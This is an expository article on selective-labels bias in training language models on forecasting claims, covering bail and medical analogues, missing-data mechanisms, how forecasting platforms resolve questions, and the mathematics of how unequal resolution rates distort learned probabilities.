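# Selective labels: the bias from training AI on claims that resolve

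## What are selective labels, and why do claims about the world have them?

Selective labels are outcomes that exist for only some of the cases in a dataset, where the process that determines which cases have one may be related to the outcome itself. Researchers first described the problem in courts, banks and hospitals. It also arises when an AI system learns from whether its statements about the world turn out to be true, because some statements resolve quickly, some slowly and some never.

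On one day in December 2026, a language model might give a probability of 0.8 that the temperature in Dallas will pass 60°F the next day, 0.6 that Japan will have fewer than 115 million inhabitants in December 2036, and 0.7 that artificial intelligence will make people's working lives more meaningful. A weather station's readings will settle the Dallas claim within a day. A statistics office will settle the claim about Japan, but not for ten years. Nobody will ever settle the claim about working life, since people could agree on every fact about work and still disagree about whether it had come true. Anyone who gathers training data a month later will have an outcome only for the Dallas claim.

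Each of the three is a claim, meaning a statement about the world, given with a probability, that is either true or false. The one about working life barely qualifies, because its wording leaves open what would make it true. A claim resolves when someone can score it against a known outcome. It is unresolved if it has no such outcome when the training data are collected, even if one will come later. A claim's horizon is the time between making it and the date by which it should resolve, which is one day for Dallas and ten years for Japan. An example's label is the outcome attached to it for a model to learn from, recorded as 1 for true and 0 for false.

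### Why anyone trains on outcomes, and how

Language models usually learn to give good answers by having people, or another model, grade them. This works badly for many claims because the grader can't check them. A person who reads the claim about Japan can judge whether the reasoning sounds sensible but can't check the claim itself, and neither can a second model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model grading another model's forecast is mostly going over the same information again, and can pass on its own biases. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer at once. Elections and court cases can't be checked instantly, but they do end. The paper says that "Time creates free supervision", because the outcome eventually provides a label that nobody has to write.

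*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the outcome as the natural label for a forecast, but warns that a model whose probabilities reach 1 in training has probably not learned to search and reason well. The outcome is a coarse label because it is always 1 or 0, even when the best possible forecast was 0.6. Claims correctly given a probability of 0.6 still turn out false four times in ten, so a single resolved claim teaches a model very little. Training needs thousands of them, which already favours the kinds of claim that resolve in large numbers.

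To learn from a label, a model needs a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The model's 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if Dallas passes 60°F and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, for a belief p and a stated probability q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero when q equals p. Turtel and colleagues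 train with a different proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the claims it puts at 0.7 come true. Calibration is easier to achieve than a good Brier score. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if they can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

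In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, each attempt gets a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score and the event happens. An attempt that ended with a probability of 0.8 gets −0.04 and one that ended with 0.6 gets −0.16, so the adjustment makes the reasoning that led to 0.8 more likely.

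The method works, at least on claims that resolve. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 5,120 questions about events in the news. They tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Before training, the model had a Brier score of 0.247, hardly better than answering 0.5 to everything. Afterwards it scored 0.179, and its calibration error (the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) fell by half. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. But a question without an outcome cannot have a Brier score, so the test doesn't measure how well the model does on claims that stay open.

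### The judge and the missing outcome

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the difficulty its name and used bail as its main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would fail to return to court if released. The outcome is known only if the judge releases the defendant, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore those whom a judge thought safe enough to release, and they are not a random sample of the people who came before the court.

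Let X be the recorded features of a case, such as the charge and the defendant's age and earlier arrests. Let the label Y be 1 if the defendant would fail to appear after release and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if Y is observed, which here means that the judge released the defendant, and 0 if it is not. A court wants to know the probability that Y is 1 for any defendant with features X, but the records show it only for those whom a judge released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on those records estimates the probability for released defendants with features X, rather than for all defendants with those features.

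The two answers can differ because judges know more than X. A judge sees whether the defendant's family came to the hearing and how the defendant behaved, but the database doesn't include either. Imagine 100 defendants whose files are identical. Fifty of them have family in court, the judge releases those fifty, and five fail to appear. If the judge had released the other fifty, twenty of them would have failed to appear. The failure rate in the data is 10%, while the true rate for people with that file is 25%. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would recommend releasing all 100, and its data would contain no evidence of the mistake.

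Selective labels leave an algorithm untested where it is more generous than the human decision-makers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had made, repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. But when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The case for replacing people with an algorithm often rests on these untested approvals.

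*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of pretrial decisions in New York City to estimate how much an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated the results of letting it decide. The records couldn't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied, among other things, on courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges gives some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

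Those are large gains, and both are upper ends from simulations. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the possibility that judges care about something other than what the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequity. What looks like a bad prediction might then be a sensible decision with a different aim. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reexamined the same New York data using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which allows for judges having their own priorities and some information the data lack. Rambachan estimates, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, that even with those allowances at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The question remains open for the other judges, as one should expect when the data can't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

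Medicine has the same gap wherever doctors choose whom to test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Over ten years 51% of them had a mammogram, and about 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The data don't show how many of the other 49% had cancer, so the rate in the whole group could be anywhere from about 1.5%, if none of them did, to about 50%, if all of them did. The higher figure is implausible, but ruling it out takes knowledge from outside the data. Balachandar and colleagues use published cancer statistics, which put the overall rate near 2%. That implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested women, about a third of the rate among the tested. A model trained only on the tested women and applied to everyone would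 therefore overstate the risk for the untested half.

Some hospital datasets label every untested patient "healthy", which hides which patients have unknown outcomes. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that because doctors test women for heart disease too rarely, a model trained on such records may learn that women need fewer tests. The equivalent for claims is to mark a claim false because no report of the event has turned up yet.

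### Three ways for a label to be missing

Some gaps in the data are harmless. Statisticians classify gaps by what the chance of observing a label depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin.

Labels are missing completely at random when the chance of observing a label depends on neither the features nor the outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). For example, a clerk might accidentally ruin every twentieth file, regardless of guilt. The remaining files are a smaller but fair sample, so the only loss is in precision.

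Labels are missing at random when the chance of observing a label depends on the recorded features but, given those, not on the outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The term is a poor one, and Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, use an imagined dialogue between a clinician and a statistician to clear up the confusion it causes. Labels can be missing at random even if they are missing much more often in some groups than in others. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of students who take a calculus test at the start of a course and another at the end. Weak students drop out more often, so more of their final scores are missing. If dropping out depends only on the first score, then students who stayed resemble those with the same first score who left, and an analyst can use their final scores to estimate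 the missing ones.

Suppose instead that some students drop out because they can't follow the course, whatever they scored at the start. Among students with equal first scores, the ones who left would have done worse than the ones who stayed. These scores are missing not at random, which means that whether a score is missing depends on the unseen score itself, even after taking the recorded features into account. Bail is an example, because the judge acts on information that is relevant to Y but missing from X. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* explains why statisticians find this case so difficult. General-purpose methods can handle the other two mechanisms, but this one requires the analyst to model how the gaps arose, separately for each problem. The analyst also can't tell from the data which mechanism is at work, because the values that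 would distinguish them are the missing ones.

Even the milder mechanism has a condition, called positivity, that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release such defendants, a model has no released murder suspects to learn from, even though the charge is in the file and the judge had no secret information. Any prediction the model makes about murder suspects is extrapolated from people accused of other crimes.

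### Who selects when the cases are claims

A claim about the world gets its label by passing four filters in sequence, not by a judge's decision.

The bluntest filter is how long a claim takes to resolve. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model on new questions every day. At 8 p.m. it collects questions whose answers should be out the following day, and at 8:30 the next evening it looks up the answers and computes rewards. Claims with a horizon of two days or more cannot enter. Turtel and colleagues allow more time, but their horizons still run only from days to several weeks. Each claim's horizon is recorded, but no claim with a long horizon has a label. This is a failure of positivity, the same as for New Hampshire's murder suspects.

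The calendar can also select on the outcome itself. Consider 100 claims, each that some company will go bankrupt before the end of 2036, and suppose 30 of them will come true at an even pace over ten years. A bankruptcy resolves its claim on the day it happens. Survival resolves nothing until the deadline. After two years six claims have resolved, every one of them true, although the true share among all 100 is 30%. No list of recorded features repairs this, because whether the label has arrived depends directly on what the label is. A trainer who kept only the resolved claims would be teaching the model that companies always fail. (Claims about a fixed date, such as Japan's population in December 2036, do not have this particular problem. True or false, they resolve at the same time.)

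Before a claim's resolution date can matter, the claim has to be written in a form that can resolve, and programs increasingly do this writing. Han and colleagues use fixed rules and templates to draw candidate questions from 72 websites, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on a given April day will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model then removes questions that fail any of three tests, one of which is that public evidence must be able to settle the answer objectively. About 2,000 questions a day remain, and the system keeps 500, balanced across subjects. Selecting questions this way is good practice, because a vague question would produce a noisy reward or none. But it also excludes the claim about meaningful working lives, along with any claim on a subject for which no website publishes regular results, and balancing the subjects afterwards cannot restore those claims.

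Then a resolver has to find the answer. The resolver may be a person, a lookup program or another language model, and it can fail even when the event is over. In *FutureWorld*, a separate program for each source fetches the outcome. If the source has published nothing, or the program cannot match what it finds to the question, the question drops out of training. Over five days, Han and colleagues found that an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, even though the question writer had picked only questions that should resolve by then. Turtel and colleagues use a language model that reads later news, and they discard any example it cannot resolve with high confidence.

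There are reasons to doubt that such failures are random. Some of the missing answers in *FutureWorld* belong to events that organisers postponed or cancelled, and when the question is whether something will happen by tomorrow, postponement is close to a "no". News coverage has a similar slant. A merger makes headlines when the companies sign, but a merger that never happens may get no article at all, so a resolver that reads the news should find it easier to confirm a yes than a no. Neither paper measures how strong this effect is in practice, though Turtel and colleagues concede that their automated pipeline may introduce biases and gaps in coverage.

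The model can also be a selector. In both of these systems it only answers the questions it receives, but an assistant that writes a report on Japan's economy chooses its own claims. It can write that the population will fall below 115 million by 2036, that the population will keep shrinking, or that demographic pressures will persist. The first claim can eventually get a clear label, but the last is too vague to ever get one. This case is the most similar to bail, because the party that makes the prediction also determines whether anyone will be able to check it. As with the judge, the choice may depend on things that no dataset records, such as the model's confidence.

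### Where the comparison with bail fails

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. "Censoring" has an older and milder meaning in statistics. In a study of survival times, a patient who is still alive when the study ends is censored. The researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long, and they could have learned more by continuing the study.

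Waiting longer can't reveal what a jailed defendant would have done if released that day, because jail removed the chance to observe it. Some medical outcomes are also permanently unknowable. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, no later record can show whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which deals with predicting neurological recovery, resorts to experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose treatment left no outcome to observe.

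Most unresolved claims differ from the outcomes that a judge's decision prevents, which waiting can't reveal. Leaving a claim out of a dataset doesn't affect the event, so Dallas reaches its temperature whether or not a program manages to look it up. Some of the questions that *FutureWorld* discards after one failed lookup could still be answered on a later day. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call the discarding a waste of potentially valuable training signal. For the benchmark they run alongside the training, they wait an extra day before collecting answers so that more questions resolve.

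The remedy is limited, because claims go unresolved for different reasons. The claim about Japan just hasn't resolved yet. A claim about what two ministers said to each other in private may have a definite answer that no one will ever find evidence for. The claim about working life has no fact to label until someone decides what "meaningful" means, whereas the jailed defendant, if released, would have either come to court or not. Waiting helps only with claims like the one about Japan, and it can take years. The label for Japan's population will arrive around the start of 2037, long after anyone has stopped training the model that made the claim.

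## Which questions resolve on forecasting platforms?

Forecasting platforms are useful for studying how claims gain or lose labels, because the people who run them try to ask only questions that will resolve. On Metaculus, people give probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. On Polymarket, they bet money by trading tokens for the possible outcomes, usually yes and no. A token pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as the traders' probability for that outcome. Both platforms resolve the great majority of questions that fall due. Most of the selection happens earlier, when someone chooses the question and its deadline.

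### Writing a question that can resolve

Metaculus users can't ask when the United States will collapse, which the site's guidelines give as an example of a poor, ambiguous question. The guidelines suggest asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. A published report can settle that question, but a country's score can fall without the country collapsing. The 2050 label will therefore apply only to the score, and the question about collapse will never get one.

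A precise question may still not be published. Any logged-in user can propose a question to Metaculus, but moderators edit the wording and choose which questions to publish. They reject some good questions so that each published one gets enough attention from forecasters. They also give priority to a few fields, such as artificial intelligence, health and geopolitics.

Polymarket's subjects follow what people like to bet on. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compiles records of 770,880 markets up to March 2026. Sports and cryptocurrency made up 78%, politics 6% and science less than 3%. Most of the cryptocurrency markets asked whether a price would cross a threshold.

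Tests of AI forecasters share these patterns and add their own. ForecastBench, for example, combines platform questions with questions generated from databases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reprints a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which come from a single database of armed conflicts. All the questions from that database follow one of two templates, which ask whether a country will record more of some type of event over 30 days than its recent average, or more than ten times as many.

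Some researchers write questions from old news articles after the outcomes are known, so the outcome can affect which questions get written. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. Journalists write little about it after that, so a program working from later articles is unlikely to generate a question about its third-quarter revenue. The question would have been sensible in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

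### From 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions

Researchers can count the questions that were drafted, though not the ones nobody thought of. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models with web access write forecasting questions. The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One model proposed up to seven rough questions for each text, 14,073 in all, and another rewrote every question with exact criteria for yes and no.

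Three more models then scored each draft, one on whether it was a worthwhile forecasting problem, one on whether its wording was unambiguous, and one on whether a program would be able to find the answer. The researchers kept only drafts that got the top mark from all three. The top mark on the last test was "very certainly yes", so they discarded drafts whose answers could "probably" be found. After they also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

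The other 12,574 included trivial and duplicate questions as well as unresolvable ones, but the strict marking probably most affected questions with obscure sources or contestable wording.

The deadline removed additional questions that the count of drafts doesn't include. Bosse and colleagues told the system to write questions that would resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The system therefore had to write questions about the next three months even from the 500 starting texts that explained forecasts of companies' revenue in 2030 and 2035.

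The short deadline also affected the answers. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, close to the roughly 30% that Bosse and colleagues report for Metaculus. One common type of question was whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no, because large institutions are slow. Many of the same plans might have resolved yes with a two-year deadline. (Questions that resolve before their deadline lean towards yes.) The 30% therefore depends heavily on how people choose deadlines and is a poor measure of how often announced plans succeed.

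### Closing a question without an answer

Only administrators can resolve a public question on Metaculus. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as yes or no, or close it in one of two ways that give nobody a score and leave the question without a label. They mark it Ambiguous when they can't establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict. They mark it Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's criteria didn't cover what happened or one of its assumptions failed. Before Metaculus introduced the Annulled category in April 2023, it called both kinds Ambiguous.

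Administrators try to avoid this. If a question's source disappears, they look for an equivalent source, unless the question forbids it. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group that decides how the question resolves.

Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear route to yes but none to no. Whether such a question gets a label depends on its outcome. Suppose a question asks whether two ministers have made a secret deal. A confession would resolve it as yes, but years of silence wouldn't prove there was no deal, so the question could realistically end only in yes or annulment. A dataset of such questions would contain only yeses, however rare secret deals were. Forecasters would also learn to always answer yes, because they would be scored only when yes was right.

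Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% and estimate 3.9% for their own system. For the second figure, an expert forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found three that needed annulment. A prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely then gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

The paper presents this as better than Metaculus, but the interval includes 8%, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. The comparison also favours the system because its questions extended only about three months ahead. Metaculus says that good questions are harder to write for more distant dates, since the writer has to anticipate more of what could go wrong.

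All three questions failed for lack of data. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. For the other two, the sources the question allowed didn't publish the figures it needed. The shutdown is more worrying for anyone building a training set, because it can remove the labels from every question that relies on the same agency, all for the same unusual weeks.

An automatic resolver may fail to detect that a question has no answer. The system used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which between them would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which settled their disagreements, annulled five, or 0.3%. In the sample of 100, the system annulled one of the three questions that needed it and resolved the other two as yes or no. Invented labels like these are worse for training than missing ones because they teach the model something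 false.

Two more of the 100 had the wrong answer. In the full set, one question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. Answering it requires searching a database, but the Gemini models wrongly answered no because they found no news reports.

### How Polymarket settles a market

Polymarket decides outcomes through UMA, a blockchain system, rather than through administrators. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody pays to challenge the proposal within two hours, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Someone who proposes a wrong answer, or proposes too early, loses the bond.

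A challenger posts a bond of the same size, which opens a second round with a new proposal. If someone challenges that proposal too, holders of UMA's token debate the evidence for one or two days and then vote over about two more days. The whole process takes four to six days. Simple markets on whether a price will go up or down skip this process because a program resolves them by comparing two readings from a price feed.

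Polymarket's recorded resolution time is later than the event, by a delay that depends on UMA's procedure. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of 2.37 million Polymarket markets, therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule. Measuring horizons by resolution dates would make every claim look slightly longer-term than it was.

The procedure tends to produce an answer, even when a cautious judge might decline to give one. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's format allowed only one outcome to be true. However, UMA can report that a question has no answer. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes one special value for cases such as a cancelled game and another for a proposal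 made too early.

In another market, traders bet more than $200 million in total on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that people proposed and disputed both answers before the token holders settled on no. A model trained on that label learns how the voters understood the word "suit".

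Such cases are rare, though published figures for disputes differ by a factor of about seven because they count different things.

| Source | Disputed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 558 events | 140,582 Polymarket events by October 2025 | 0.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 2,358 markets | about 700,000 settlements by March 2026 | 0.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes | 2.12 million proposals by the end of August 2026 | 0.2% |
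| Kota (2026) | no count given | proposals to UMA | 1.5% |

Jia and colleagues say only that the 2,358 disputed markets are under 1% of those settled through UMA, but the share is about 0.3% by their count of settlements. The highest figure, from Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), covers all of UMA, which other applications also use.

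The wider denominator probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Polymarket has more than two million proposals, disputed at a rate of 0.2%, so the overall rate could reach 1.5% only if the other applications had a great many disputes. Kota's figure may describe an earlier period, before routine sports and price markets increased the total. For Polymarket in 2026, 0.2% to 0.3% is the better estimate.

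Politics accounts for 20% of the disputed events in Wen and colleagues' data, but 6% of the markets in Jia and colleagues' March records. The two studies sort subjects differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doubtful labels are several times more common in politics than elsewhere.

Better wording might not prevent many disputes. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and the best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and changing facts. That may be right, but the test shows only that 2025 models couldn't reliably predict disputes from the rules, and the dispute over the suit was plainly about the meaning of a word.

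### Questions that are not due yet

By September 1, 2026, 93.5% of the 3.29 million entries in Jia and colleagues' catalogue of Polymarket had a final resolution. This share is high mostly because the typical market ends quickly. If a platform opened 1,000 markets on the next hour's bitcoin price and one on the climate in 2036, 99.9% of its markets would have resolved by the evening, but it would have no label for any question about the next decade. Among the Polymarket entries that people had traded but that had no final resolution, 60% had not yet reached their end date.

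The older hobbyist site PredictionBook gives a better idea of how horizons are spread. Of 47,548 predictions with known outcomes, made over about 13 years, 76% had a horizon of less than a year, 15% of one to three years, 6% of three to five years and 3% of more than five. These counts leave out predictions that were still open, so they understate how often people made long-range ones, but they do describe the predictions a trainer could have used.

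Traders on prediction markets have little financial reason to bet on questions that take years to resolve. Suppose a trader believes that a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true and can buy a yes token for $0.60. The expected profit is $0.10, or about 17%. That is an excellent return if the claim resolves next month. If it resolves in ten years, the return is about 1.6% a year, well below what a savings account could pay, and the trader can't use the money in the meantime without selling the token. Few people therefore trade on distant events, and there is little reason to open markets on them.

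PredictionBook involved no money, but most of its usable predictions were also short-term. Slow feedback is part of the reason. Someone who wants to become a better forecaster can learn from hundreds of one-month questions in a year, but has to wait a decade to learn how a ten-year question turned out. Tournaments also have deadlines. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money when the tournament ends, so a question due in 2040 can't help decide who wins this year. When organisers do ask about the distant future, the labels come slowly. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, 38 of 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

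For AI models, the range of usable forecast horizons is getting even shorter. To test a new model without waiting, researchers ask it about events between the end of its training data and the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues show that this period is shrinking because developers now train on more recent data and replace their models sooner. If the period is four months long, researchers can only test forecasts up to four months ahead. If developers start to update models continuously, the method may stop working.

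Careful testing further limits which questions can be used. One set of test questions from 2023 and 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At that time, a tester could know the answer only if it was yes, so a model that knows roughly when the test was made can infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer the tester could have confirmed by the test date, whatever it turned out to be. This is sound advice, but it excludes any question with a distant deadline, even one that has already resolved.

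At least one common filter works in the opposite direction, raising the average time that the remaining questions took to resolve. Researchers often drop questions that few people forecast, to remove personal ones such as whether a user will lift weights today. On Manifold, a platform that uses play money, more than half of the questions that resolved each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that the filter also removes reasonable questions that resolved too fast to attract many forecasters. But the filter can't add long-running questions that have no outcome yet.

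Platforms report the share of questions they annul, but this rate leaves out far larger losses. An annulment rate of 3.9% would remove about 58 of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, after the filters had already removed 12,574 drafts and the deadline had ruled out everything beyond December 2025. An annulled question still has a page showing its wording, its forecasts and the reason it was closed. A question due in 2040 has forecasts but no outcome, and a question that nobody managed to make precise leaves no record.

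## What does a model learn when it is scored only on resolved claims?

Training only on resolved claims biases a model when true claims resolve more or less often than false ones. The model then learns how often claims come true among those that resolve, which differs from the rate among all claims. Losing half the outcomes at random would shrink the dataset but not bias it.

Suppose a model cannot tell 1,000 claims apart, and 200 of them are true. Suppose also that 90% of the true claims resolve but only 50% of the false ones do, perhaps because news reports are more likely to confirm that an event happened than that it didn't. The training set then contains 180 true claims and 400 false ones. About 31% of these are true, so a model that assigns each claim a probability of 0.31 scores better than one that assigns the correct probability, 0.2.

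### The probability that scores best

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the model can see about it. Let r₁ be the chance that the claim resolves if true, and r₀ the chance that it resolves if false. A share p·r₁ of such claims will be true and resolve, and a share (1 − p)·r₀ will be false and resolve. The rest don't affect the score.

If the model gives all these claims the same probability x, the expected Brier penalty per claim, counting unresolved claims as zero, is

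p·r₁·(1 − x)² + (1 − p)·r₀·x²

Raising x shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its slope, 2(1 − p)·r₀·x − 2p·r₁·(1 − x), equals zero. Solving for x gives the best-scoring answer, q:

q = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

With p = 0.2, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.5, that is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 0.31.

The log score and every other proper scoring rule lead to the same q, so switching between them can't solve the problem. A proper rule gives the best expected score to the actual probability among the claims it covers, which is q for resolved claims.

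The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₀

Selection multiplies the odds by r₁/r₀. In the example, the true odds are 0.25 and the ratio is 1.8, so the learned odds are 0.45, which is again a probability of 0.31.

| True probability p | Learned q if r₁/r₀ = 1.8 | Learned q if r₁/r₀ = 10 |
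|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Only the ratio of the resolution rates for true and false claims matters. Even if 95% of claims never resolve, the model learns the right probability as long as true and false claims resolve equally often. A high overall resolution rate still limits the error. If 96% of claims resolve and p is 0.2, then q must lie between 0.167, when all the missing claims are true, and 0.208, when they are all false. The question about a secret deal between two ministers is the extreme case. It can realistically resolve only as yes, so r₀ is zero and q is 1 however small p is.

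The same formula applies to patients' medical records. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of the HbA1c blood test in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*. Doctors tend to order the test when they suspect diabetes, so patients with high values are more likely to have a result on file. Multiplying the odds by r₁/r₀ adds log(r₁/r₀) to the log-odds. If this constant is the same for every patient, an analysis of the tested patients gets everyone's risk wrong but still ranks them correctly.

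The ratio between a claim's chance of resolving if true and its chance if false probably differs from claim to claim. Suppose a claim about a court case has a true probability of 0.3 and is equally likely to resolve whether it is true or false, while a claim about a merger has a true probability of 0.2 and is 1.8 times as likely to resolve if true as if false. The model learns 0.30 for the court case and 0.31 for the merger, so it ranks the merger claim higher even though that claim is less likely to be true.

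### A test that rewards the error

Testing the model on other resolved claims won't reveal the problem if the same process selected them. On the resolved claims in the opening example, an honest forecaster who says 0.2 has an average Brier score of 0.226, while one who says 0.31 has 0.214 (lower is better). On all 1,000 claims, the honest forecaster would have the better score, 0.160 versus 0.172, but nobody can compute those scores without the missing outcomes. The honest forecaster would also look badly calibrated, since 31% of the resolved claims it put at 0.2 came true.

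Public judgment of forecasters can work in a similar way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though an appeal later cleared them. Forecasters don't face trial over earthquakes that don't happen. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general result by the statisticians Gneiting and Ranjan. If someone multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast changes from the true distribution to that distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to one. For a claim that is either true or false, with weights r₁ and r₀, this gives the formula for q.

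Lerch and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10,000 random numbers. One forecaster made the best possible forecast, predicting the average of the distribution that produced each number. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the numbers, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of the numbers, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The reversal disappeared when the numbers were easy to predict. The formula for q behaves similarly, since a ratio of 1.8 moves a probability of 0.5 by 14 points but one of 0.01 by less than a point. Selection distorts forecasts most when the outcome is uncertain, which is also when a forecast is most useful.

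*Forecaster's Dilemma* is about people who may notice the incentive and exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends that evaluators group forecasts by stated probability, rather than by what happened, and compare each group with its average outcome. This is the usual calibration check, and it works if every forecast in the group has an outcome. It fails here because more false claims than true ones are missing from the group.

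Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that scored well more likely, without the model needing to notice any incentive. Attempts ending near 0.31 score best on average, so the trained model learns to give the correct probability that the claim is true *given that it resolved in time for the training data*. A user who asks about a new claim doesn't know whether it will resolve, and usually wants to know only whether it is true.

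### Wrong answers and missing regions

If resolution depends only on the model's inputs, r₁ equals r₀ for each kind of claim, and q equals p. Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 sports claims, half of them true, and 1,000 political claims, a tenth of them true. If 95% of the sports claims and 40% of the political ones resolve, regardless of the outcome, then 38% of the resolved claims are true, compared with 30% of all 2,000. But a model that can distinguish sports claims from political ones by their text will still learn the correct probabilities, 0.5 for sports and 0.1 for politics.

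The feature must be available to the model. If the trainer's database records the subject but the model's input leaves it out, the model can only learn the misleading 38%. A language model can usually identify a claim's subject from its wording, but it may lack information about how thoroughly journalists cover a particular province or how soon that province's statistics office publishes results.

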